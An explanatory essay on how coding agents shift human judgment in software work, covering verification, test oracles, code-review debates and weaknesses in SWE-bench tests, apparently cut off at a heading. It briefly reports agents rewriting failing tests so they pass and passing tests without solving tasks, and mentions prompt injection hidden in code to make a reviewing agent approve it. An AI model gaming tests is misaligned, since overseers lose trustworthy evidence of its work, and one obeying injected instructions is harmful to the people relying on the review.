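# Where human judgment goes when automated checks take over the inner loop of software work

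## What automated checks decide and what they leave open

A coding agent is an AI system that edits a software project's files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until it judges a task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Earlier AI tools suggested the next few lines of code and left the programmer to test them. An agent also tests its code, so a person may not look at the code until it has passed every automated check the project has. What happens to the remaining mistakes, and to the attention people used to spend finding them, depends on what those checks can settle.

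### The inner loop

In an invented example, an online shop needs a function (a small, self-contained piece of a program) that calculates refunds. A developer types a request for a function that refunds the full price up to 30 days after purchase, withholds 10 percent after that, and refunds nothing on an order the customer never paid for. The developer adds four tests, each pairing an input with its expected answer. The refund for an $80 order should be $80 on day 5, $80 on day 30, and $72 on day 31, and the refund for an unpaid order should be $0.

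*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the simple loop behind OpenAI's agent. The agent sends the user's request to a language model, which returns either an answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The agent runs the command, appends the output to the text it has already sent, and queries the model again. A turn can include hundreds of tool calls and ends when the model returns a message to the user instead of a tool call.

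For the refund function, the agent might start by finding and reading the code that stores orders, then write the function. A compiler tries to translate the program into a form the machine can run and stops at a misspelled name, which the agent corrects. The agent then runs the tests. Three pass, but the day-30 order gets a refund of $72 because the draft gives the full price for "fewer than 30 days" and the intended rule was "30 or fewer". The agent changes the comparison and runs the tests again. All four pass, and it reports that the function works. This fast cycle of writing, checking and repairing is the *inner loop*. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides it into gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

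By default, the model decides when the work is finished. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for Claude Code users, also describes a stricter arrangement in which the user sets the goal beforehand, such as a score of 90 on a tool that grades web pages, with at most five tries. Whenever the model tries to stop, a second model checks whether the page has reached the score and, if it hasn't, sends the first one back to work until the tries run out. In the guide's simplest example, where the agent adds a "like" button to a page and tests it, the user still checks the result by hand before asking for anything more.

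### The outer loop

Someone at the shop decided that software should calculate refunds, and settled on 30 days. Someone will also have to judge whether it gives customers and the accounts department what they need, and someone will choose the day it goes live. Deciding what to build, judging the result and releasing it make up the *outer loop*, which takes days or months, while the inner loop takes seconds or minutes.

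Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, separates a "why loop", which turns ideas into working software, from a "how loop", which builds the software. The how loop contains several nested loops, with the innermost iterating on code, a wider one on stories (small pieces of work), and a still wider one on whole features. Morris expects people to keep the why loop because they are the ones who want what it produces. It is far less settled who should run the levels between the why loop and the code loop.

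The agent usually hands over its change as a *pull request*, a proposal to add new code to the main codebase. A person or another AI then examines the proposal before anyone accepts it, a step called *code review*.

### Two ways for the refund to go wrong

The refund function goes live in a shop whose cancellation page already sends the money back when a customer cancels, but leaves the order marked as paid in the database. A customer cancels on day 2 and writes in on day 5 to ask about the money. A support worker presses "Refund", and the function pays out a second $80. All four tests still pass. Everyone in accounts knew that a cancelled order has already been refunded, but nobody had written it down.

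The shop has now had two different kinds of error. The day-30 slip was an *implementation error* because the code did not follow its *specification*, the written statement of what the software must do. Here the specification is the request and the four tests. The double refund is a *specification error* because the code meets the specification, but the specification leaves out part of the *intent*, which is everything the shop wanted, whether or not anyone put it into words. The double refund is also a *silent defect*, since it passes every check a reviewer has seen.

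Software engineers use *verification* to mean checking that code meets its specification, and *validation* to mean checking that the software does what its users need. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference in two questions that students still learn: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" The refund function passes verification but fails validation. Neither more tests of the same written rules nor a formal proof would have helped. A proof could show that the function follows those rules for every possible order, but the function would still let the second $80 through.

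In a 2026 essay published by the technology publisher O'Reilly, a developer describes having Claude Code build an app, in about two minutes, to work out when to leave home for the bus. The agent picked the wrong stop, so the app accurately predicted the wait for buses going the opposite way. The essay's more serious example is a web service that has clean code and a safe database query but lets any logged-in user delete anyone else's data. Nobody had written down the requirement that only administrators may delete data, so a reviewer who read only the code could not tell that anything was missing.

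### Where the right answer comes from

Each of the shop's tests contains an expected answer that the developer had to get from somewhere. Researchers use the term *test oracle*, which goes back to a 1978 paper by William Howden, for whatever decides whether an output is right. They call the difficulty of finding a reliable one the *oracle problem*.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues that predates large language models, defines an oracle as a partial function. Given some things done to a program and the responses observed, it returns true, false or, for some cases, nothing. The shop's tests are partial in this sense, since they give verdicts on four orders but none on a cancelled one. The survey then posits a ground truth G, an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer. It calls a real oracle D *sound* if everything it accepts is right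 (D(a) ⇒ G(a)) and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). The shop's tests are sound on the orders they cover. For example, $80 is the correct refund on day 5. The trouble is that somebody concludes from these four right answers that the function is right, which no test justifies.

Barr and colleagues conclude that when no automatic oracle is good enough to judge a program's output, the last source of the right answer is a person, who knows informal expectations, norms and facts about the trade. At the shop, the person with that knowledge works in accounts, and nobody consulted them.

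Language models can now write the tests too, which makes it harder to see where the expected answers come from. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve such models and examined what could justify the verdicts in each. Their running example is a program that recognises leap years. A tester could learn that 1900 was not a leap year from a written rule, a second program, the model's general knowledge, or the output of the program under test. Two tests can therefore look identical even though their expected answers come from different sources. An oracle taken from the code itself will catch later changes to the code's behaviour but miss any bug already there. Just over half of the studies reach their verdicts without a specification.

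Suppose the agent had written the shop's tests after the function, by running it and recording the results. A fifth test might then state that a cancelled $80 order gets $80 back, and it would pass until somebody fixed the bug. Experiments support this concern, at least on small programs. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites work by Konstantinou and colleagues in which the expected results in model-written tests tended to match what the code did rather than what its programmers intended. In that work, fault detection fell from 25 percent to about 14 percent when models wrote tests from faulty code.

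The shop's developer, who wrote tests first, is unusual. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that research on coding agents neglects their users, reports that developers rarely prepare a test suite before prompting and that the AI produces tests along with the code. The tests then no longer count as independent evidence, so the user has to check both the code and whether the tests capture the intent, and many users cannot do either. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) describes the oracle problem as more pressing now because non-experts increasingly rely on code they cannot reliably validate.

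### Tight and loose checks

A check is *tight* when it is fast, takes little effort to run, and gives an unambiguous, repeatable result. The four refund tests run in a moment with almost no effort, either pass or fail, and will give the same result tomorrow. Asking accounts if the refunds look right is a *loose* check because it takes days and somebody's working time, and two accountants may disagree. Tightness doesn't depend on whether the check tests for the right thing. The fifth test, which treats the double refund as correct, is as tight as the other four.

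Agents improve fastest where checks are tight, partly because a tight check lets an agent find out within a single task that an attempt failed and try again without waiting for anyone. Anthropic therefore advises users to make checks as quantitative as possible, and recommends counts of passing tests and score thresholds as stopping conditions. It also shows how to tighten a check that a person would normally do by eye. The user tells the agent to open the changed page in a browser, click the new button, compare screenshots from before and after, and start over if the browser logs any new errors.

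The other reason is training. Improving a model requires judging a huge number of attempts, which a test suite can do and a panel of human reviewers could not. Wang and colleagues describe research, including SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, that automates the creation of both practice tasks and the means of checking the answers. Most benchmarks for coding agents also use unit tests, so the progress that is easiest to produce is also the easiest to see. Their scores would show little about whether an agent is getting better at guessing what a shop wants.

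### An argument from 1986

The idea that the hard part of software work is the part checks leave open is much older than coding agents. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1987) divided the difficulties of software into accidents and essence. Accidents come with the tools of the day, and include slow machines, clumsy languages and the labour of putting an idea into code. The essence is the web of interlocking concepts that the code expresses. High-level programming languages had removed many accidents, and Brooks credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, but "deciding precisely what to build" remained the hardest single part of the job.

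Brooks's reasons apply well to the refund function. Brooks argues that clients do not know what they want, and usually do not know which questions they need to answer to find out. Nobody can specify a modern product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. Even perfect verification shows only that a program meets its specification, and much of the work is debugging the specification.

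If Brooks was right, most of the work would remain even if an agent removed all the effort of coding. But Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time; he hadn't measured it. His essay also recommended rapid prototyping, because clients discover their requirements by using something. An agent can give the accounts department a working refund page the same afternoon, and someone there might well have tested it with a cancelled order. Producing code quickly may therefore also make some specification errors easier to find, provided that the right people look.

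### How much of the work agents do now

On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, more than 40 percent of the pull requests opened in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17 percent in March. Both EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) and Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, take these figures from the company. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, roughly six times as many as in March. Together, these figures imply that the total number of pull requests more than doubled in half a year, so reviewers face many more of them, with a larger share drafted by agents.

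Other figures also show high or growing use of AI, though they measure different things. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the programmers' site Stack Overflow in which 31 percent of developers used agents in 2025 and 59 percent in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that the toolmaker JetBrains found 90 percent of developers using agents weekly and put the AI-generated share of code at 47 percent. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous fall, with all of it subject to engineers' approval. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that nobody has measured the industry-wide share.

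### Errors, effort and whether the effort works

These percentages don't directly show what happens to mistakes. That requires measuring three things separately, and people who argue about coding agents often confuse them.

*Error burden* is how many errors arise at each stage of the work and what they cost. The refund function had one implementation error, which the inner loop removed in seconds, and one specification error, which reached customers. Boehm estimated decades ago that fixing a mistake in the requirements can cost 100 times as much once the software is in use as it does while people are still writing the requirements. An agent may well shrink that ratio by rewriting the function in minutes, but the rewrite will not recover the money the shop has already paid out twice.

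*Oversight effort* is the time and attention people put into directing and checking the work, and it may not go where the errors are. The shop's developer could spend an hour reading the finished function line by line and find nothing, because the code matches its specification. People may also check one part of the work closely and another part hardly at all. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Most reported a lighter workload, though many found supervision mentally demanding. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely.

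*Effective oversight* is checking that finds the errors present. Wang and colleagues define a similar quantity, verifiability, as V = E[A(s, y*)], the expected agreement A between a person's verdict s on the agent's work and the true verdict y*. A reviewer who approves the refund function scores zero on it. The formula does not include the reviewer's hours or confidence, which can move in the opposite direction from V, for instance under automation complacency, the tendency to watch a usually reliable machine less closely. V is also harder to measure than hours or confidence, which a time log or questionnaire can record, because somebody has to know y*. Researchers can plant an error in advance or wait for one to surface.

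## Four views of where human judgment goes

When agents write, test and repair the code, developers have time for other work. Practitioners disagree about where that time, and the judgment that went with it, goes. One view is that people move to deciding what to build and whether to release it. Another is that they get stuck reviewing the agents' code. A more pessimistic view is that they gradually stop checking it, and the boldest is that machines will take over the decisions about what to build and release as well. A person can hold more than one of these views. The engineer Addy Osmani argued for the first two between June and August 2026. They are consistent because developers can be stuck in code review even if their attention belongs on what to build and release.

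### Judgment moves outward

Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, assumes that agents can run the inner loop and asks where people still add something. In Osmani's account, people choose the problem, the architecture and the standard for the result before the loop runs, and afterwards decide which checks to trust and when the evidence is good enough to ship. Within the loop, Osmani recommends leaving the work to machines wherever they give a faster and more repeatable signal. Osmani works on Claude Code at Anthropic, and so has an interest in developers taking this advice.

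One of Osmani's examples is a sign-in page. A developer asks an agent to let users sign in with GitHub. The page has room for three providers, so the agent adds GitHub and drops another provider that customers wanted. Nobody had told the agent to keep the existing providers. Agents also sometimes rewrite a failing test so that it passes, so every check can pass despite the mistake. A person could have prevented the mistake by writing down the requirement beforehand, or caught it by trying the finished page. Either would have been quicker than reading all the code.

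Morris separates the why loop from the how loop and describes three positions a person can take relative to the how loop. Someone *outside* the loop states the outcome and leaves the method to the agent. Someone *in* the loop inspects each line, and becomes a bottleneck because agents generate code faster than anyone can inspect it. Morris recommends being *on* the loop, which means building and maintaining the agent's *harness*, the collection of specifications, checks and guidance that steers its work. When the output is bad, a person in the loop corrects the code or tells the agent to, while a person on the loop changes the harness so that the next attempt comes out right.

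At the online shop, a developer in the loop would patch the refund function to check for cancelled orders. A developer on the loop would add a rule that no function may pay a customer without checking what the shop has already refunded, along with a test to enforce it. Unlike the patch, the rule would also protect next month's gift-card function. But someone has to discover the double refund before anyone can write the rule.

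Andrew Ng, who founded the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, has a method for making such discoveries early. Ng's letter *Make All Your Tokens (and Your Brainwork) Count* describes the specification as one of the hardest things to produce and a key place to add human knowledge. Ng considers AI tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, to be cheap and human tokens very valuable. Still, for a new product Ng spends only ten minutes on a rough specification. The agent then builds a prototype in 20 minutes, and Ng looks at the result and revises. Many of these prototypes had confusing screens, and Ng doubts that any amount of thought beforehand would have revealed the problem. Each correction goes into a file that the agent consults, and sometimes into the test plan, so that the agent cannot finish a later version until it has checked that point.

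A second letter, *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software*, describes loops of different lengths. The agent's loop takes minutes, the developer's loop of reviewing and steering takes tens of minutes to hours, and feedback from outside users takes hours to weeks. In 2025 Ng spent much of the developer's loop hunting for bugs by hand. Now that agents test their own work, Ng spends more of that time on the product. While building a typing game for a daughter, Ng left the agent to work alone for around an hour at a time and mostly reconsidered the visual design, the cat costumes the child could unlock and how an adult would log in.

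Ng and Osmani give different reasons for keeping people in these outer positions. Ng avoids the word "taste" and says instead that people have a *context advantage*, because they know more than the AI does about the users and the setting. A person has to stay involved for as long as that is true. The shop is a good example, since the accounts department knew about cancelled orders and the agent did not. If the agent learned what the accounts department knew, this reason for keeping a person involved would no longer apply.

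*Own the Outer Loop* (Osmani, 2026) centers on *answerability*: someone must be able to explain what changed, why it was safe and what happens if that judgment was wrong. Agents can approve and release changes within a policy, but only people bear the consequences, however much the agent knows. This is a good reason for a person to own the decision, but a much weaker reason to expect the decision to be a good one, because a manager can be answerable for a release without having understood it.

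### Judgment piles up at code review

Two months before writing about relocation, Osmani made the best-known kind of argument for the opposite worry. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to work because senior engineers happened to read code faster than juniors wrote it. Reviewers kept up without anyone planning for it, and they learned how the system fitted together along the way. Agents now write code quickly, but people read no faster than before, so the slow step is a person becoming confident that a change is right.

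In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) asks what breaks when a developer goes from 200 lines of code a day to 2,000. Suppose a colleague can carefully read 400 lines an hour. Reviewing the developer's code would go from half an hour a day to five hours, on top of the work the colleague does with their own agent.

Each line may also be harder to review than before. A human author knows why the code looks as it does, and a reviewer checks that reasoning. An agent's reasoning usually disappears once it has produced the change. That reasoning also covers only how to do the task, and includes no human judgment about whether it was the right task, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the purpose. Osmani quotes a developer who said that reviewing an agent's pull request meant being the first human ever to see the code. Part of this looks fixable,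 since the agent could attach a log of what it was trying to do and which options it rejected. But the log could only include requirements the agent knew about, so at the shop it would have contained nothing about cancelled orders.

A second model could read the code, and Osmani recommends using one because it finds real bugs. The objection is to relying on model review alone. When one model writes the code, another reviews it and a third decides whether the work is finished, all three may miss the same things, especially if they come from the same family. Their agreement then makes people confident in code that nobody has understood. A model also reviews only the code it is given, so it rarely notices a requirement that nobody wrote down.

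Some developers are content to let review work pile up. A software maintainer writing in Adventures in Nodeland reviews every line that ships and reports being limited now by skill at reviewing rather than speed at coding, which is "exactly how it should be". For a security fix, the maintainer wants to know not only whether the tests pass, but also whether the change closes off the attack and whether it is the right fix or merely one that works. In the maintainer's view, developers who stop reviewing code stop taking responsibility for it.

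Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, defends review on different grounds. Houck, who works at DX, a company that studies developer productivity, argues that review did more than find defects even before AI arrived. It also spreads knowledge of the system, gives a team a sense of shared ownership and lets junior engineers see how experienced ones think. Without these other purposes, full automation would look inevitable. A company that automated review could lose these benefits without seeing any rise in bugs. Houck would have AI handle routine checks and flag risky changes, so that people can spend their reviewing time on what needs judgment. He also blames teams for part of the review queue, because they were submitting oversized, badly explained changes long before agents made the habit worse.

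Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, argued with Houck on a conference panel and then wrote a reply, *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (Laycock, 2026). She shares his worry about teams that understand less and less of their own software, but she thinks they should deal with it before the code is finished. In her view, code review was never the best place for most of the jobs it has accumulated. Teams should compare alternative designs before building one of them. Junior engineers learn more by working beside an experienced colleague than by reading that colleague's comments afterwards. A team can agree on the architecture at a whiteboard and then enforce it with *fitness functions*, automated tests that check whether the system still has the agreed structure. Machines can check formatting and known security problems.

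That leaves *review by exception*, in which a person looks only at changes that fundamentally alter the architecture, cross a sensitive security boundary, could do wide damage, or leave the team unsure. Laycock is equally unenthusiastic about an AI that imitates the human reviewer, because it would speed up the review process without anyone asking why the process exists. She wants engineers to understand "systems, not diffs" (a diff is the list of lines a change adds and removes).

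This is a strong answer to Houck, because pairing and joint design plausibly teach more than comments on finished code. It is less convincing as a way of catching mistakes. The refund function was short, familiar and worried nobody, so it would not have counted as an exception. Under Laycock's approach, the design session would be more likely to catch the mistake, provided someone invited the accounts team.

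Others who want people to read less code make similar points. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) agrees that catching bugs is the wrong way to think about review, and values review for steering the code and getting several people's perspectives on the product. In *Read Less, Steer More*, ezyang (2026) describes coaching junior developers who asked how to get better at reading code because using agents required so much of it. ezyang advised them to change the problem instead, arguing that a developer who treats an agent's output as something to read has already failed.

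By Osmani's account, Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta, works alone, runs 20 to 30 agents at once, ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans before the agents start, so a human has still thought about the purpose of each change, and an automated gate checks the results. Osmani finds this approach reasonable for Chen but dangerous for most readers, who have colleagues, many users and ten-year-old systems. The amount of human review should depend on the *blast radius*, meaning how much harm a failure would do.

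Laycock's reply is about where attention should be, so it can be right even if the pile-up claim correctly describes where attention is now. Companies have measured longer review delays as agents spread, but those delays are compatible with her view that much of what is in the review queue should never have been there.

### Judgment fades

The views so far all assume that people will keep checking something, but Simon Willison, a programmer with 25 years' experience, noticed in May 2026 that he was checking less and no longer read every line his agents wrote, even for production systems. He had always distinguished *vibe coding*, in which a person accepts whatever the AI produces without looking at the code, from *agentic engineering*, in which a professional uses agents but applies everything they know about security, maintenance and performance. He considered vibe coding fine for personal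 tools but irresponsible for software that other people depend on.

Willison leaves some of Claude Code's work unread because it has been reliable. When he asks it for a routine piece of a web service that runs a database query and returns the results, he knows it will get it right. He compares this with managing engineers at a large company. If another team provides a service for resizing images, the engineers who use it don't read its source code. They read the instructions, resize some images and investigate only if something goes wrong. Willison finds the comparison helpful, but it makes him uncomfortable because Claude Code, unlike a human team, has no reputation to lose. He also sees a risk that each unread change that works will make it easier to leave the next one unread. This would be an example of *normalization of deviance*, a term from the study of the Challenger disaster for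 the way people come to accept a departure from safe practice when nothing bad follows.

Engineers at Anthropic describe the same drift more cheerfully. In interviews for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), one compares Claude Code to Google Maps. The engineer first used Maps only on unknown routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and now follows it on the daily commute, trusting that its route takes every option into account.

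Reading less can be perfectly rational. Let *q* be the share of changes that contain a serious error, *d* the share of those errors that a reader would find, *L* the cost of letting one through and *c* the cost of reading a change. Reading pays for itself when

q × d × L > c.

Suppose reading a change costs $20, a missed error costs $2,000, and the reader finds half the errors. Reading is then worthwhile only if more than 2 percent of changes contain an error. As agents improve and that share, *q*, drops below 2 percent, a sensible developer stops reading.

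Nobody observes *q* directly, because a reviewer sees only the errors they find, which is *q* × *d*. If 4 percent of changes are faulty and the reviewer finds half of the faults, they see two faulty changes in every hundred. If the reviewer's skill slips so that they find only a quarter, they see one, and the agent seems twice as reliable even though it has not changed. Some of the missed errors will surface later, as the double refund did, but perhaps not for months.

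Ekrem (2026) set off a debate in November 2026 with the essay *If you stop writing code, you also get worse at reviewing it*, which argues that programmers have exempted themselves from a rule every other craft accepts, that skill declines without practice. If the jazz guitarist John Scofield gave up the guitar and only told other people what to play, asking for changes until the record sounded good enough, nobody would believe that his own musicianship was still improving. Ekrem likewise expects that a novelist who stopped writing and only gave feedback, mostly on AI-written prose, would steadily become a worse writer. Ekrem advises programmers to keep practising problem-solving as much as coding, because people learn some lessons only by getting things wrong, and doubts that developers who promise to review everything Claude produces are reading even half of it.

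Ekrem's analogies make it likely that people who stop writing get worse at *writing*, which is a slightly different claim from the one in the title. Reviewing is closer to what a record producer or an editor does, and some excellent editors have never written a novel. Botmonster Tech's *Stop writing code and you get worse at reviewing AI code* (2026) connects the two skills by arguing that reviewers spot bugs with instincts they acquired by writing code, and that those instincts dull with disuse. It suggests writing the riskiest 10 percent by hand. In the Anthropic interviews, a security engineer describes Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior, which only someone with experience would recognise as a problem. Anthropic calls this difficulty the "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well takes supervision, and supervision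 takes the skills that heavy use may erode. Arthur's *What We Lose When Coding Becomes Reviewing* points out that this is a frank admission from a company that sells the agent.

People can lose their understanding of a particular system much faster than they lose a general skill. Spinellis observes in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that a programmer working unaided on unfamiliar code has to understand it before getting anywhere. AI assistance removes that requirement, even though working with AI demands a better understanding of the system than working without it. Osmani ran into this with a feature for marking favourites in his own project. The tests passed and the page looked right in a browser, so he approved the change without knowing what was in the code. Nothing broke, but when he wanted to adjust a small visual effect a few days later, he could not explain how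 the feature worked and had to go through it step by step.

### Machines take the outer questions too

Programmers stopped reading compiler output long ago, and hardly anyone calls that a loss of judgment. People who expect automation to continue see the decline of code review the same way. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, recalls that programmers on internet forums first dismissed AI-written code as slop, then adopted it while vowing never to hand over review. Martin, who reviewed code by hand for years, expects them to abandon that vow too.

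Martin now follows a rule he set for himself, "I will not read a line of this code". He admits this isn't safe, and treats it as a constraint that forces him to build other protections. Automated rules block faults common in AI code, such as duplication and meaningless tests. Several different models then review each change. One is given only the diff, another the whole project and another only the specification, so that they are less likely to miss the same faults. The agents keep writing, reviewing and fixing in a cycle without being reminded.

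For a service that reports live American football scores, Martin would begin with what a user needs: the scores match what is happening on the field, the service answers within 200 milliseconds, and no passwords leak into the logs. Agents turn these requirements into tests, and Martin then uses the service himself and tries to break it. He keeps responsibility for the requirements and this final trial because a wrong specification could lead all the reviewing models to the same wrong result. He has not fully worked out how to keep requirements accurate at such speed, and expects that to be the next bottleneck. His essay predicts the end of human code review, but his own practice is a thorough example of moving human judgment outward.

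Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, claims that agents can serve every recognised purpose of code review, including the spread of knowledge, since they can write explanations and update documentation whenever the code changes. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) calls the common compromise, in which agents write code and humans must review it, a dead end because it doesn't scale and offers little assurance, as reviewers approve long, plausible changes that they cannot examine properly. Monperrus proposes having an independent agent review each change and bring in a person only when the agent is uncertain or the change exceeds a set risk threshold.

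Monperrus answers several objections. A reviewing agent might miss a defect and approve the change, so Monperrus would require several different models to agree and would train them to admit uncertainty. The models that write and review the code might share blind spots about security, so Monperrus would leave security approval to models that specialise in cybersecurity. Monperrus would move judgments about architecture and ethics to design documents, requirements work and monitoring after release, which is close to Laycock's position. Monperrus has no complete answer to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in the code that cause the reviewing agent to approve it.

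Monperrus keeps human oversight for changes whose correctness depends on "requirements that no agent has been given access to". This exception is larger than it looks, because an agent cannot report uncertainty about a fact it has no reason to think exists. In the double refund case, nothing in the code or the request would have led an agent to suspect such a requirement. Monperrus also expects developers to become "specifiers" who state requirements precisely. Like Martin, he automates review and leaves people to decide what the software should do.

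Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and heads it at Anthropic, goes further. Fortune (2026) reports that his method is to find the bottleneck, solve it and move to the next. Claude now does the code review at Anthropic, though a human still approves the result, and automated routines handle maintainability and security. Cherny applies the same reasoning to product decisions. According to WorkOS, he has hundreds of Claude instances reading social media, bug reports and internal messages for product ideas. Most of the ideas are bad now, but he expects most to be good within months. In *Head of Claude Code*, a Lenny's Newsletter podcast interview transcribed by Versolexis, he also describes Claude going through feedback and usage data and starting to suggest what to ship.

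Cherny sells the product in question, but one of his stories is still useful. He used to forbid classes, a common way of organising code, throughout Claude Code. Engineers added them at weekends and he removed them on Mondays. Then the model began writing classes too, and the business results were as good or better. His rule had been a preference, and some of what experienced people call judgment may also be preference that can be dropped without harm.

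The double refund cost the shop $80, so it was not a matter of preference. An agent with access to the payment records might still have caught it by seeing two refunds against one order. Ng's context advantage could therefore shrink even if the models don't improve, because companies give agents more to read. Morris describes a process that might bring this about, in which agents receive test results, production data, records of how customers use the software and commercial results, and recommend changes to their own harness. People first approve each recommendation themselves, then let the agents score them, and eventually let high-scoring changes through automatically. Morris concedes that for common, standard work this may end up looking like having no human in the loop. But much of that data exists only after customers have used the software, so an agent might learn about the double refund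 only after the shop has paid it.

How far a company can go therefore depends partly on which mistakes it can tolerate. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, responds to a prediction by Thorsten Ball, another builder of coding agents, that "code review will die". Osmani agrees that people will stop reading most code line by line, but expects them to keep deciding what ships. Unlike a compiler, an agent doesn't reliably give the same answer twice, so nobody can certify it once and then trust its output, and trust has to come from the checks around it. How fast practice changes will depend on how much work it takes to check code that nobody has read, and on how hard it is to undo the failures those checks miss. A shop can recover from many failures by refunding customers and apologising, while a hospital often cannot undo a wrong dose.

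### Five points of disagreement

Martin, Monperrus, Osmani and Laycock all expect people to read less code and think harder about purpose, so their views are closer than their titles make them sound. Their important disagreements are about facts, and evidence can inform each one.

1. What passing checks shows. Martin ships when the tests pass and his own trial turns up nothing. Osmani warns that an agent may have changed the test. If a pass is strong evidence that the software is right, Willison's unread code is a reasonable economy. If it is weak evidence, he has been lucky.

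2. Which errors remain. Moving people outward makes sense if agents and tests remove most implementation errors and leave mainly specification errors. If plenty of ordinary coding mistakes still get through, a developer who has given up reading code for writing specifications has left too early.

3. Where time goes. Ng reports spending less time on bugs and more on the product, while Houck and Osmani see reviewers falling behind. Time records could settle which is more common, though not which is better. They could also show people spending less time on both, as one would expect if judgment is fading.

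4. Whether checking works. The maintainer who reads every line assumes that careful reading finds what matters. Monperrus thinks that human approval of agents' code has become a formality, and Ekrem thinks that reviewers are losing the ability to do better. Hours of review cannot decide between them, but experiments that count missed defects can.

5. Whether a machine can check intent. Ng keeps people involved for as long as they know something the AI does not, and Cherny expects that period to be short. The test is whether an agent can work out a requirement that nobody wrote down, or at least recognise that it should ask. An agent that reliably asked the shop what happens to cancelled orders would take away much of the case for keeping people upstream, though someone would still have to answer.

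## What passing the automated tests establishes

Martin's rule of not reading the code is safe only if the inner loop has removed the implementation errors. Studies of agents' code from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the loop removes most of these errors but leaves enough to make the rule unsafe.

### Four tests for 110 million orders

The shop's refund function takes a price, a number of days and a payment status. With prices up to $1,000 in whole cents, a year's worth of days and three statuses (paid, unpaid and cancelled), there are about 110 million possible orders. The developer tested four. Someone who has read the function can reasonably trust it with the rest, because code that compares the number of days with 30 will treat day 6 like day 5. Someone who has seen only the test results doesn't know the code works that way. More tests would cover more orders, but only a formal proof would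 cover them all.

Much of the evidence on how often wrong code passes tests comes from *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects that OpenAI released in 2024. Each task starts from an *issue*, a bug report or request that the project's developers have already resolved. The agent sees the issue and the old code, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes meant to resolve the issue. A grader then runs tests that the agent never sees. Some should fail on the old code and pass on the new, while others check that everything else still works. The tests come from the original human fix, and the developers who wrote them wanted to check that fix and had no reason to anticipate every wrong one.

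*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two weaknesses in automated tests. A *coverage gap* is code that no test runs. A *semantic blind spot* is code that a test runs without checking for the error in it. In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, had to give a database password to another program through a Python function that accepts only text. The password can also be a number, so correct code converts it to text first. The project's test used only the password "secret", and 25 patches that left out the conversion passed.

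To find more cases like this, Yu and colleagues had a language model write additional tests. Some targeted code near the fix that no test had run. For others, the model first invented wrong patches that passed every existing test, then wrote tests to reject them. A first batch of new tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests that ran more of the code raised that only to 198, whereas adding tests written to reject the invented patches raised it to 251. So even tests that run every line of a program give only weak assurance that it is correct.

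The researchers ran new, stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the official tests, from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. Some of the new tests were too strict because they required details of the human fix. The researchers found this problem in 53 tasks and corrected it by hand. When those tasks were excluded, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches.

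The researchers also examined 100 of the rejected patches. In 47 the basic logic was wrong, and another 35 handled the main case but missed others. Most of these look like implementation errors. The password patches, for example, failed because of how a Python function works, and getting them right required no inside knowledge of Django's plans.

This affects the decision to stop reading code. In the earlier example, reading was no longer worth its cost once fewer than 2 percent of changes were faulty. If one in five is faulty, $20 of reading would prevent $200 of expected losses. Many of these errors would cost far less than the $2,000 assumed there, and newer agents probably make fewer of them, but at the example's costs the error rate would have to fall tenfold for reading to only break even. Error rates have fallen a long way before. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*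 (2025) cites a check of older automatic repair tools in which only 11 of 84 test-passing patches were correct.

Outside benchmarks, agents often write the tests too, and some of those tests could hardly fail. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, studied 86,156 changes that agents made to test files and warn that a test without an *assertion*, a statement of what the result should be, runs the code but verifies nothing. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow software and found that, for most of the fixes that projects had merged, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they gave no evidence that the fix worked. The researchers also generated their own tests for 30 merged fixes and found that 14 changed the software's behavior in ways the description didn't mention. Models also sometimes pass a test without solving the task.

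### What maintainers would accept

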